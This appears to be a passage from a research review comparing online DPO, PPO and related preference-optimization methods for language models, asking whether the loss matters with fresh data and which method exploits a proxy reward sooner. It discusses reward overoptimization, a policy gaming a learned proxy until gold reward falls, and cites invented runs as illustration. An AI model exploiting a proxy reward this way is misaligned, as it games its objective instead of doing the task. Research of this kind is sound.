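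Testing whether the loss matters once the data are fresh requires giving both methods new responses at every update and the same labeller. The relevant evidence is Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs without staleness, Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online runs, and Sun and colleagues' comparison of RPO with RLOO. The differences are mostly small and change direction between tasks, so the controls on tuning, drift and judges matter most for this question. A 6-point gain from fresh data can persist under a poorly chosen learning rate, but a 1-point gap between losses may not.

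Exploiting a given proxy "sooner" can mean doing so after fewer updates or after less drift. In the invented runs, online DPO passes its peak first by number of updates. We can't tell which is first by drift, because PPO stops at a KL of 10, where online DPO is still improving. A high final win rate doesn't show which method exploits the proxy sooner, because a policy can score well and still be close to its decline.

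Sun and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Both methods' gold rewards fell in their runs with a learned reward model, but they compared RPO with RLOO rather than hard-label DPO with PPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted gold win rate against drift for PPO and online DPO with a shared proxy, but over only 256 updates. A direct test would train both methods against a shared proxy with the same number of samples per prompt, tune each with the same number of trial runs, and continue every run until the gold reward had clearly fallen. It would then report the number of updates and the drift at which each method's gold reward peaked, and how steeply it fell afterwards.
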